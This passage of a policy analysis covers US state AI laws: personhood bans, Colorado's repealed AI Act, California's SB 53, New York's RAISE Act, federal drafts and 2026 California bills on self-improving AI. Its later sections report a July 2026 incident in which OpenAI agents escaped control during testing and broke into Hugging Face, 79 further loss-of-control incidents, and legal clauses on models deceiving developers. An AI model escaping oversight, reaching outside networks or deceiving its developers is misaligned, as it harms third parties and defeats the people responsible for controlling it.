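Rost also warns that these laws could discourage research, and compares them to the Dickey Amendment, which in 1996 barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control." The amendment did not forbid research on gun violence, but the CDC's funding for it fell by 96 percent and stayed low for about 24 years. Rost concludes that institutions acted on the signal "without any enforcement needed."

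Besides sending a signal, Congress took $2.6 million out of the CDC's injury budget, the amount the agency had spent on gun research the year before, and some members had tried to close its injury center. CDC officials had good reason to think that another gun study would cost them money. The 24-year gap ended when Congress set aside $25 million for gun research in its 2020 budget.

State personhood laws don't affect research budgets, as Rost acknowledges. Much of the work on AI consciousness takes place at companies, private foundations and universities that don't depend on the Idaho or Tennessee governments for money. A single federal agency dominated funding for gun-injury research, but no state has a comparable position in AI research. The enacted laws also don't declare that AI lacks consciousness, so they give a cautious administrator little reason to refuse a study of it.

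The comparison would fit better if Ohio or Missouri passed a nonsentience law. A professor at a state university there might hesitate to seek funding to study something the legislature had declared impossible, and state agencies might stop asking about it when they buy AI systems. These effects are still a guess, since Rost reports no canceled study or lost grant. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also published research on emotion-like representations inside its model in April 2026, after three of the laws had passed.

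### The lawsuit over Utah's law

The only lawsuit over one of these laws came from an animal rights group, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which sued in January 2025. It argued that Utah's law violates the state constitution's separation of powers because it prevents judges, who develop the common law case by case, from even considering whether an animal could be a person.

The group's position was difficult because it conceded that legislatures may define and modernize the law. American courts have also tended to reject animal personhood claims by telling advocates to ask a legislature, and Utah's legislature had now decided against them. Liebman concludes that judges should stop deferring to legislatures on animal personhood.

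The State of Utah (2025) replied that the group had no concrete injury that would give it standing to sue, and that no American court had recognized legal personhood for animals. In May 2025 the trial judge dismissed the case as one the court could not properly decide, without ruling on the constitutional argument. Rost's article describes the suit as pending, which may refer to an appeal.

An AI developer would have had an even weaker case, because no developer had asked a court to treat its software as a person. That also helps explain why nobody has sued over the AI part of any of these laws.

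### Why Washington has not reacted

The four laws cost AI companies nothing because they do not require them to test models, change answers or publish documents. Companies also mostly want the law to treat their models as property. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found "virtually no organized opposition" to the bills. Because no industry is asking for relief, there is no pressure for defensive preemption.

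The laws are also consistent with current federal law. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that an AI system cannot be an author under the Copyright Act. Executive Order 14365 targets state laws that burden developers, and defining "person" does not burden them. Maynard said in HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) that his bills did not conflict with the order, partly because it exempts child safety. He attributed their failure to the Senate, where many bills stalled, and there is no sign that the White House opposed HB 3546.

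Ohio's HB 469 might get a different response because it combines a ban on AI personhood with a clause on developers' liability. Only the liability clause is likely to provoke opposition. It resembles the Missouri bill that raised fears of losing broadband money, and a company facing claims for every indirect harm would have good reason to ask the federal government to intervene.

Claggett hopes that enough state laws will persuade Congress to ban AI personhood nationwide, but no such effect is documented so far. The main federal AI proposals of 2026 deal with developers' safety plans and state preemption, not AI personhood. No court is known to have relied on any of the four laws, no company is known to have changed its practices because of one, and no poll has measured whether they changed anyone's view of AI. AI Frontiers, which opposes the laws and would have reason to report any damage,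 describes their immediate impact as small.

These declarations could matter later if a judge were inclined to recognize an AI system as a limited legal person. Even then, someone could get around them by forming a company, which would be a legal person, and letting software run it. None of the four laws clearly prohibits this.

### California's resolution and Montana's right to compute

The California legislature made a much earlier declaration about AI in 2018, when it endorsed the 23 Asilomar principles in Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215, sponsored by Kevin Kiley, a Republican. Researchers and executives had drawn up the principles in January 2017 at a conference in Asilomar, California, organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Under the principles, AI systems should be safe throughout their working lives, and people should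 avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons.

Concurrent resolutions like this one do not go to the governor and have no legal force, so companies and the federal government had nothing to object to. The resolution may have helped make AI safety a respectable subject in Sacramento, but California's later laws on AI developers followed ChatGPT, a new governor and several years of lobbying, any of which explains them better. The resolution's sponsor, Kiley, did not reliably support state regulation afterward. He won a seat in Congress and voted for the 2025 House budget bill that contained the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, though the ban was one clause in a very large bill.

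Montana's declaration, the Right to Compute Act (Senate Bill 212), favors the industry. It became law in April 2025 and requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Judges apply nearly the same test to laws that limit fundamental rights such as free speech, and most laws fail it. The act also requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure, such as a power plant.

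The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has since adopted a model right-to-compute act, and legislators in Ohio and elsewhere have introduced similar bills. The federal government has no reason to resist these bills, because they advance the goals of the president's order. They also do not limit federal power, since a state cannot exempt its residents from federal law.

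The Montana act was close to symbolic when it passed, because the state had few restrictions on computing to strike down. It can't stop a later legislature from passing a specific AI law that overrides it. But towns and state agencies have to follow it, and a developer could invoke it against a county that tries to block a data center. A Montana judge would have to decide whether a pause on construction restricts the use of "computational resources" or only the use of land. If the developer won, counties would lose much of their power to keep data centers out.

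## Colorado's AI Act, repealed before it took effect

Colorado legislators meant their AI Act to bind companies, unlike the four state laws declaring that AI is not a person. They passed it in May 2024 with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, but postponed it and then replaced it before it took effect. Its influence could therefore come only from its text and the prospect that it would take effect.

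### What the act would have required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident, such as one on hiring, loans, housing, insurance, health care or schooling. The act was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination," which it defined as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition included impact, a company could break the law without intending to discriminate.

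If an employer bought software that ranks job applicants, the act would have treated the software company as a developer and the employer as a deployer. It required both to use reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable discrimination. It also required the developer to give the employer documents on the software's training data, limits and bias testing. A developer that learned its software had probably discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

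The employer needed a written program for managing the risk of discrimination and had to assess the software's impact at least once a year. It had to tell applicants about the software before making a decision and give rejected applicants the main reasons. Those applicants could correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with a person reviewing the appeal if that was technically feasible.

The act was milder than this list suggests. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and a company that followed the act's procedures would be presumed to have used reasonable care. Employers with fewer than 50 workers were exempt from most of the paperwork if they did not train the system on their own data. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that supported the bill, complained of "very weak enforcement provisions" in The Colorado Sun (2024).

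### A governor who signed with reservations

On 7 May, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill, arguing that legislators had rushed it. Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies, shared some of these doubts. His administration had asked the sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, to set up a task force instead, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Polis signed the bill anyway on 17 May. He wrote to legislators that he hoped it "furthers the conversation, especially at the national level," as Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported. He thought there was enough time to fix the act before it took effect on 1 February 2026.

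Four weeks later, the governor, the sponsor and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised in a joint letter to revise the act (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024). They proposed to narrow the definition of AI, spare small companies that only use other firms' software, and replace advance disclosures with investigations after the fact. They also wrote that they wanted Colorado's action to show federal policymakers that states were interested in a national framework.

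Few legislators or governors say so openly that a binding law is also a message to Washington. But the letter weakened the message, because a state that promises to soften its law within a month does not seem very committed to it. Companies also learned that lobbying might work before the law took effect.

The revision took almost two years. Attempts to amend or delay the act failed in the regular session of 2025, so Polis added it to a special session on the state budget that August. The session drew four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Rodriguez seemed to have an agreement between consumer groups and technology companies on a Sunday night, but it had collapsed by Monday. Legislators then only moved the start date to 30 June 2026, as The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Nearly all the votes against the delay came from Democrats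 who wanted the act to start on time. One of them, Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the original act in the House, said of the technology companies, "They don't want to be responsible."

### The lawsuit and the stay

On 17 March 2026 a working group that Polis had convened published a proposed rewrite. xAI sued Weiser on 9 April, before anyone had introduced the rewrite as a bill.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, and the judge agreed the same day. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the federal government join any equal-protection case that the attorney general certifies as generally important. The department therefore did not need a federal AI statute and did not claim that one preempted Colorado's act. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes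 in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Executive Order 14365, which criticized Colorado's act by name.

Weiser did not oppose the department's request. On the same day, he and xAI jointly asked the court to pause the case and suspend enforcement. The department filed its own version of the request, which a magistrate judge granted on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that the parties had noted that legislators might replace the act.

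The stay also covers any replacement passed in the same session. Weiser may not even investigate violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, or in the two weeks after that ruling. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to make the request. If Colorado adopted its rules on 1 January 2027, xAI could wait until 29 January to file, and the state could never penalize violations that occurred before the judge ruled. In mid-November, the case was still open and xAI had not filed for the injunction.

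### How strong the claims were

xAI argued that the act violated its freedom of speech because it would have to change how Grok answers. According to Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026), the complaint alleged that xAI would have to "abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice.

This overstates the act's coverage. The act excluded chatbots that provide information under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. It probably would not have covered Grok's ordinary conversations if xAI had such a policy. If an employer used Grok to rank applicants, xAI's duty of care would have covered only the uses xAI had intended and contracted for. Rejecting a job applicant is conduct that states have long regulated, even when software recommends the rejection.

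xAI had a better argument about the statements that developers would have to write. Judges usually allow a state to require plain facts about a product, but they are more skeptical when a company must give an opinion on a disputed question. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made online companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. A duty to describe the "foreseeable" risks of discrimination is somewhat similar, although it concerned decisions on jobs and loans rather than what people read.

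On the other hand, a federal judge in a related case had already refused xAI's request to block a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, and xAI appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Colorado's act also exempted trade secrets and declared that it imposed no duty that would infringe free speech. That declaration was little help to companies, because they would still have had to guess which duties a judge would excuse.

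xAI also claimed that the act was too vague to follow. The act used familiar terms such as "reasonable care," and courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law. But a "substantial factor" included any AI output that assisted in a decision and was capable of changing it, which is broader than the ordinary meaning of "substantial." The act also limited discrimination to "unlawful" differences without specifying which laws decided that. Weiser had the power to clarify these terms by rule and had not yet done so. Most judges would probably have waited for the rules before striking down the act, and the stay put the case on that schedule.

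The Justice Department argued that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause, which limits when states may treat people differently by race or sex. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts of this claim. First, the department argued that the act compelled discrimination, because a company afraid of liability for unequal results would adjust its software by race or sex until the results evened out. Second, it argued that the act authorized discrimination by exempting systems used only to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

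If the first part succeeded, it would threaten much more than Colorado's act. Federal employment law has allowed claims over unequal impact since a 1971 Supreme Court decision, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991. In 2015 the Court accepted such claims in housing cases, while warning that they must not push companies toward racial quotas. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that the Court would eventually have to decide whether these claims conflict with equal protection, so the department's theory isn't frivolous. But Colorado's act required reasonable care rather than equal results, and a company could meet that standard by testing its software and dropping a factor that did not predict job performance.

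The exemption for diversity was the act's weak point. In 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions, and it has long refused to accept general historical discrimination as a reason to treat people differently by race. Colorado could have replied that the exemption covered recruiting more applicants, not choosing among them, and that it excused no one from federal civil rights law. Even if the department had won on this point, a judge could have struck down the exemption and left the rest of the act intact.

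### The replacement

Legislators introduced a new bill on 1 May. According to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May. Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), replaced the entire 2024 act with a shorter list of duties, most of which start on 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 replacement (SB 26-189) |
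|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| Risk program and impact assessments | Required of most deployers | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice before a decision | Normally sent to each consumer | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| After an unfavorable decision | Main reasons, correction of data, appeal to a person if technically feasible | Description within 30 days, correction of data, review by a person if commercially reasonable |
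| Developer's documents | Include tests for bias and steps to reduce it | Intended uses, types of training data, known limits and instructions |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | No |

The new law is much weaker on prevention. A company no longer has to look for discrimination before someone complains, and the 60-day rule lets most first offenders avoid a penalty. EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, also objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such systems. Health care providers, for instance, are mostly exempt except when they hire.

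The replacement is tougher on developers in one respect. It states that both developers and deployers may be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, each in proportion to its fault. It also voids contract clauses that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) told clients to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately because of the change.

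EPIC thought the repeal might make some or all of the lawsuit's claims moot. The equal-protection claim is the most likely to be moot, because the legislature removed both the duty and the exemption that the department had challenged. The FTC still targeted Colorado in July over the liability clause, but that clause makes a developer liable only if a customer used its product as intended and broke a discrimination law that already applied.

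### Whether federal pressure caused the repeal

The timing suggests federal pressure worked. The president's order singled out the act in December, the Justice Department joined the lawsuit in April, and legislators introduced the replacement one week later.

But Colorado's leaders had wanted to rewrite the act since 2024. In his signing letter, Polis had urged legislators to reconsider regulating results regardless of intent, which was also the department's main complaint. The joint letter of June 2024 proposed dropping advance disclosures. A group of mayors had called for reform in January, according to Complete Colorado (2026), and the governor's working group had published its draft three weeks before xAI sued. The legislature's session was due to end in the second week of May and the act was due to take effect on 30 June, so legislators had to pass any replacement quickly.

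It is also hard to describe Polis as giving in to Washington, because the federal government was a useful ally against his own state's law. EPIC notes that he publicly supported the Republican plan to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, while Weiser joined 40 attorneys general in opposing it.

The lawsuit may still have changed the bargaining. In August 2025, supporters of the act could refuse a bad deal because the act would take effect without one. After the stay, it could take effect on 30 June and remain unenforceable for months. Titone and Sheila Lieder, who had both criticized the 2025 delay, cosponsored the replacement. They may have preferred it to an act nobody could enforce, though the liability clause also gave them something technology companies had resisted the year before.

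The federal government was only partly responsible for that, since xAI brought the case and had agreed on a stay with Weiser before the court granted the department's version. The repeal was mainly a retreat that industry and the governor had sought for two years, and the litigation probably made it faster and harder to resist.

### Bills in other states

Rodriguez had worked with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, on identical bills that other states or Congress could use as a model. As the Colorado bill neared its final votes, Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut announced that he would veto Maroney's bill, and it died, but Rodriguez went ahead with his own. Connecticut's Senate passed a softer version in 2025, but Lamont still objected and the House did not vote on it.

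Virginia came closest to joining Colorado. In February 2025 its legislature narrowly passed HB 2094, which would also have regulated developers and deployers of high-risk AI. Critics who wrote to Governor Glenn Youngkin compared it to the European Union's regulation, which they blamed for driving away investment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk*. Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill in March, arguing that it would lead to fewer jobs and burden small companies, and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination.

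New Mexico considered a similar bill that year, HB 60, which would also have let individuals sue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) warned legislators that it would add to "a growing patchwork of State AI laws," and the bill did not pass. Colorado's act, then the only state law of this kind, was still a year from taking effect, but it helped opponents argue that there were already too many state rules.

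Texas legislators began with a bill much like Colorado's, but the law that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 bans AI discrimination only when it is intentional. It specifies that unequal impact alone does not prove intent. Illinois did pass a law in 2024 against using AI in hiring when it has discriminatory effects, but legislators had introduced that bill more than a year before Colorado acted.

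Even the bills that resembled Colorado's may have drawn on the same sources rather than copied it. Scherer traced Colorado's text to model legislation from Workday, a company that sells hiring software. Workday said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado, and Rodriguez said Connecticut's bill had influenced his. Maroney led a group of legislators from many states who discussed AI bills.

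Rodriguez defended the act at a national conference of state legislators in August 2024, according to Axios' *Colorado's AI bill in national spotlight* (2024), but he had already agreed to consider changing it. Legislators elsewhere could see that the governor who signed it wanted it rewritten and that local companies were complaining. A state that passed the same text would have been copying a law its own drafters considered unfinished. Workday had hoped other states would "align" with Colorado, but by the spring of 2026 Colorado still had the broadest AI law of any state and was about to repeal it.

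## California and New York laws on frontier AI developers

Colorado repealed its AI Act before any company had to comply with it, but California's law on developers of frontier models took effect on 1 January 2026. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, had dropped most of his original proposal, and the leading developers could accept what remained. Members of Congress have since copied parts of the law almost word for word.

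### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) calculations. Legislators use the number of calculations as a rough measure of how capable a model will be.

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from causing "critical harm," such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of such harm, and they would have needed yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Operators of large computer clusters would have had to know who their customers were and be able to cut them off, according to a 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and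 Consumer Protection Committee. The bill also provided for a new state Board of Frontier Models.

A violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training the model, and a later violation up to 30 percent. For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

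OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then appointed a group of experts, who recommended a "trust, but verify" approach in June 2025.

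Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow that advice. The Senate had passed it 37 to 0 in May, before he added the safety rules in July. The Assembly passed the finished bill 45 to 7 in September (California Legislature, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

SB 53 has no general duty to avoid harm. It mainly applies to "large frontier developers," companies that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. They must do four things:

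- Publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and how they reduce that risk, and follow it. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- Publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it.
- Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in danger.
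- Send OES regular summaries of the risks from models they use only inside the company.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the threshold.

The bill was stronger in the summer, before Wiener made concessions to satisfy opponents. A later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists what he gave up, including independent audits starting in 2030 and a revenue threshold of $100 million. He also dropped the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) blamed technology industry lobbying for the changes and compared the result unfavorably with a bill then pending in New York.

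### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It kept SB 1047's central idea, a ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

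Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, little more than a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws, on condition that the legislature amend it. The March 2026 amendments replaced much of its text with language from California's law. They removed the ban on risky deployment, changed the threshold to $500 million in revenue, and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

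| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
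| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York's RAISE Act goes further than California's law in a few ways. It sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, requires large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them, and lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules. But it lacks California's protection for employees who report dangers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

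### Whether the laws only wrote down existing practice

Senator Scott Wiener didn't dispute the criticism that SB 53 mostly requires what the leading developers already did. His office's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the bill as codifying voluntary commitments by companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had promised at a 2024 international meeting in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the Assembly voted and acknowledged that it already followed similar practices.

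Under SB 53, a company can't quietly abandon its framework. It must publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days, and the state can fine it for not following the version in force. But each company still writes its own framework. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if a model reaches a certain danger threshold, and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures." If both continue training past that threshold, only the first has plainly violated SB 53. The law therefore gives careful companies some reason to promise less.

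There is little evidence of change since January 2026. Anthropic published a compliance framework shortly before the law took effect, but it had published a safety policy since 2023. In February the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required, which OpenAI denied. SB 53 makes this an allegation of breaking state law rather than only a broken promise. No penalty under SB 53 is known yet. There is no official count of incidents because OES does not have to publish its first yearly summary until 2027.

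The largest test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report it. The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and the risk of catastrophe clearly rises. OpenAI and the state could dispute whether the July incident met those conditions.

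The state has responded mostly by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its models. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* treats the monitoring of SB 53 by Bonta's office as a separate matter. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which models slipped out of control or reached outside networks. The state seems to have learned little about such incidents through SB 53, although the law was meant to keep it informed of them.

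### What the federal drafts took from the states

Obernolte and Trahan followed their June draft, the Great American AI Act, with a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act. The bill went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Both the draft and the bill borrow heavily from California law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) visibly copies parts of SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, and the *FRONTIER Act* uses the same nine words. It also repeats the 10^26 threshold, the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, the 30-day rule for explaining changes, and the clause on models that deceive their developers. It could have taken these ideas from the companies' promises in Seoul, but the shared wording must have come from California.

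| Subject | California and New York | Federal drafts of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Over 10^26 calculations | The same | Copied |
| Safety framework | Published, reviewed yearly | The same | Copied |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it kills or injures someone | Reportable without any injury | Strengthened |
| Outside audits | None | Every six months in the June draft; yearly in the FRONTIER Act, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers | Strengthened |
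| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 15 days in the June draft | New York's dropped |
| Filings on company ownership | Required in New York | None in the June draft | Dropped |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | California also requires an anonymous internal channel | Ban on retaliation in the June draft | Weakened |

Penalties are harder to compare. The June draft's daily fines seem harsher than SB 53's, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that they may also cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day, a limit the state laws do not clearly contain.

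According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the audit requirement in the June draft expanded one in SB 315, a frontier AI bill that the Illinois legislature had just passed. California had removed audits from SB 53, but its legislators returned to the subject the next year. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed new legislation on independent audits by mid-September 2026.

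The FRONTIER Act would also revive part of SB 1047. Licensed assessors would judge whether a company had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires anyone outside the company to make that judgment. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds also differ. A company would count as large if it had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, which would cover a well-funded developer with few customers. The largest tier would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

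Not everyone who borrowed from the state laws credited them. Trahan's office had described the laws as "federalized." OpenAI went further in a blueprint published on 2 June, two days before the first draft. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal as "reverse federalism," in which Congress would codify the California, New York and Illinois measures and then preempt the states. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, which instead presents the bill as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations."

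OpenAI's blueprint is defensive preemption, but it is unusually friendly to the states. Food makers wanted a federal law weaker than Vermont's, whereas OpenAI was content with the states' rules as long as no state could add to them. That makes sense if those rules burden it little, and OpenAI would have more reason to want a federal ceiling if California tried to make them stricter.

### AB 1 and state evaluators inside the companies

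California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of their new session. The bill most likely to pass is AB 1 by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which would rewrite SB 53. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a coauthor, and Bonta is a sponsor.

AB 1 would change several things at once. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary of the bill, gives these as the main ones:

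- Developers would have to report loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026, within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- They would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it.
- Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research would have to admit "embedded evaluators," outside experts assigned by the state.
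- OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

According to *RTFB*, a reading of the bills by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), AB 1 would lower the size threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 calculations. It would also count AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk.

The evaluators are the most important change. Under SB 53, the state relies on what a company chooses to tell it, but an evaluator inside the company could notice an incident that managers had decided was not reportable. The state would also assign the evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would let developers hire their own auditors, who would have some reason to be lenient because they depend on their clients for future contracts.

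Supporters of AB 1 include several employees of the companies it would regulate. Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, but their views are not their employers' positions. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, provided legislators fix its technical problems.

Opponents have some fair points. Lowering the threshold tenfold would cover companies whose models are far from the most dangerous, although the heaviest duties apply only to companies that spend heavily. A one-hour deadline may produce many reports of incidents that developers do not yet understand. OES is best known for coordinating responses to earthquakes and wildfires, so it would have to hire people who can tell a serious loss of control from a software fault. AB 1 would create a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could supply some of that expertise.

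### SB 27 and SB 11 on self-improving AI

Two other bills deal with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then build better ones. The fear is that the process could accelerate until people no longer understand or control the results.

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would slow AI self-improvement. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between safety work and making models more capable, and independent evaluators would check the figures. The bill would cap the share of computing power that a company could spend on self-improvement and make companies wait before using a new model in their own AI research. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. According to Focal News, Becker said the bill would apply to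 the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them.

The waiting period limits how many generations of models a company can build in a year. Hypothetically, if each model took four months to build the next one, three generations would appear in a year. If the company had to wait two months before using each new model for research, each generation would take six months, and only two would appear.

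The effect of the limit on computing power is less predictable because the limit is a share. A company with 100 units of computing power and a limit of 20 percent could use 20 units for self-improvement. If it bought chips to reach 300 units, it could use 60. The limit would then restrain how a company divides its computing power more than how fast it advances, unless OES kept lowering the limit. Companies could also reclassify research as safety work or customer service, and evaluators would have to detect this.

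An OpenAI employee known online as Roon raised a similar concern. According to Mowshowitz, Roon thinks AB 1 seems good and likes parts of SB 27, but worries about using a fraction of computing power as a measure. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 anyway, but concedes that a year ago the risk of clumsy or overly aggressive enforcement would have been reason enough to oppose it.

AB 1 would let OES issue emergency orders in response to an incident, while SB 27 would let it act because AI progress was too fast. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that under SB 27, OES could intervene after finding that the pace of progress threatened security or developers' ability to control their systems. It could then limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate that research, set a minimum share of computing power for safety, or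 delay a model's internal use. Companies would probably challenge any such finding in court, since it would be a prediction about technology that does not yet exist.

Supporters argue that competition makes voluntary restraint impossible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who cofounded the group Guidelight AI Standards, said at the bill's launch that companies "are not willing to risk falling behind." A rule that binds all the leading American labs addresses competition among them but not competition from labs in China, an objection that opponents of any slowdown are likely to raise.

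SB 11, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Its effect depends on how that term is defined, because companies already use AI to help train new models. A definition covering only AI that designs its successors without human help might stop nothing at first, while a broad one could outlaw ordinary engineering. SB 27 avoids some of this difficulty because a limit can tighten gradually, whereas a moratorium needs a clear definition from the start. McNerney also introduced a companion bill to require continuous human oversight by outside evaluators.

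### Could California enforce them, and could developers leave?

California has more power over frontier AI companies than most states. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) quotes Irene Liu of Stanford Law School saying that several of them are "right in our backyard." State evaluators could visit their offices, and a California court could order their executives to comply. Much of the computing happens in other states, but a court order can bind a San Francisco company whose servers are in Texas.

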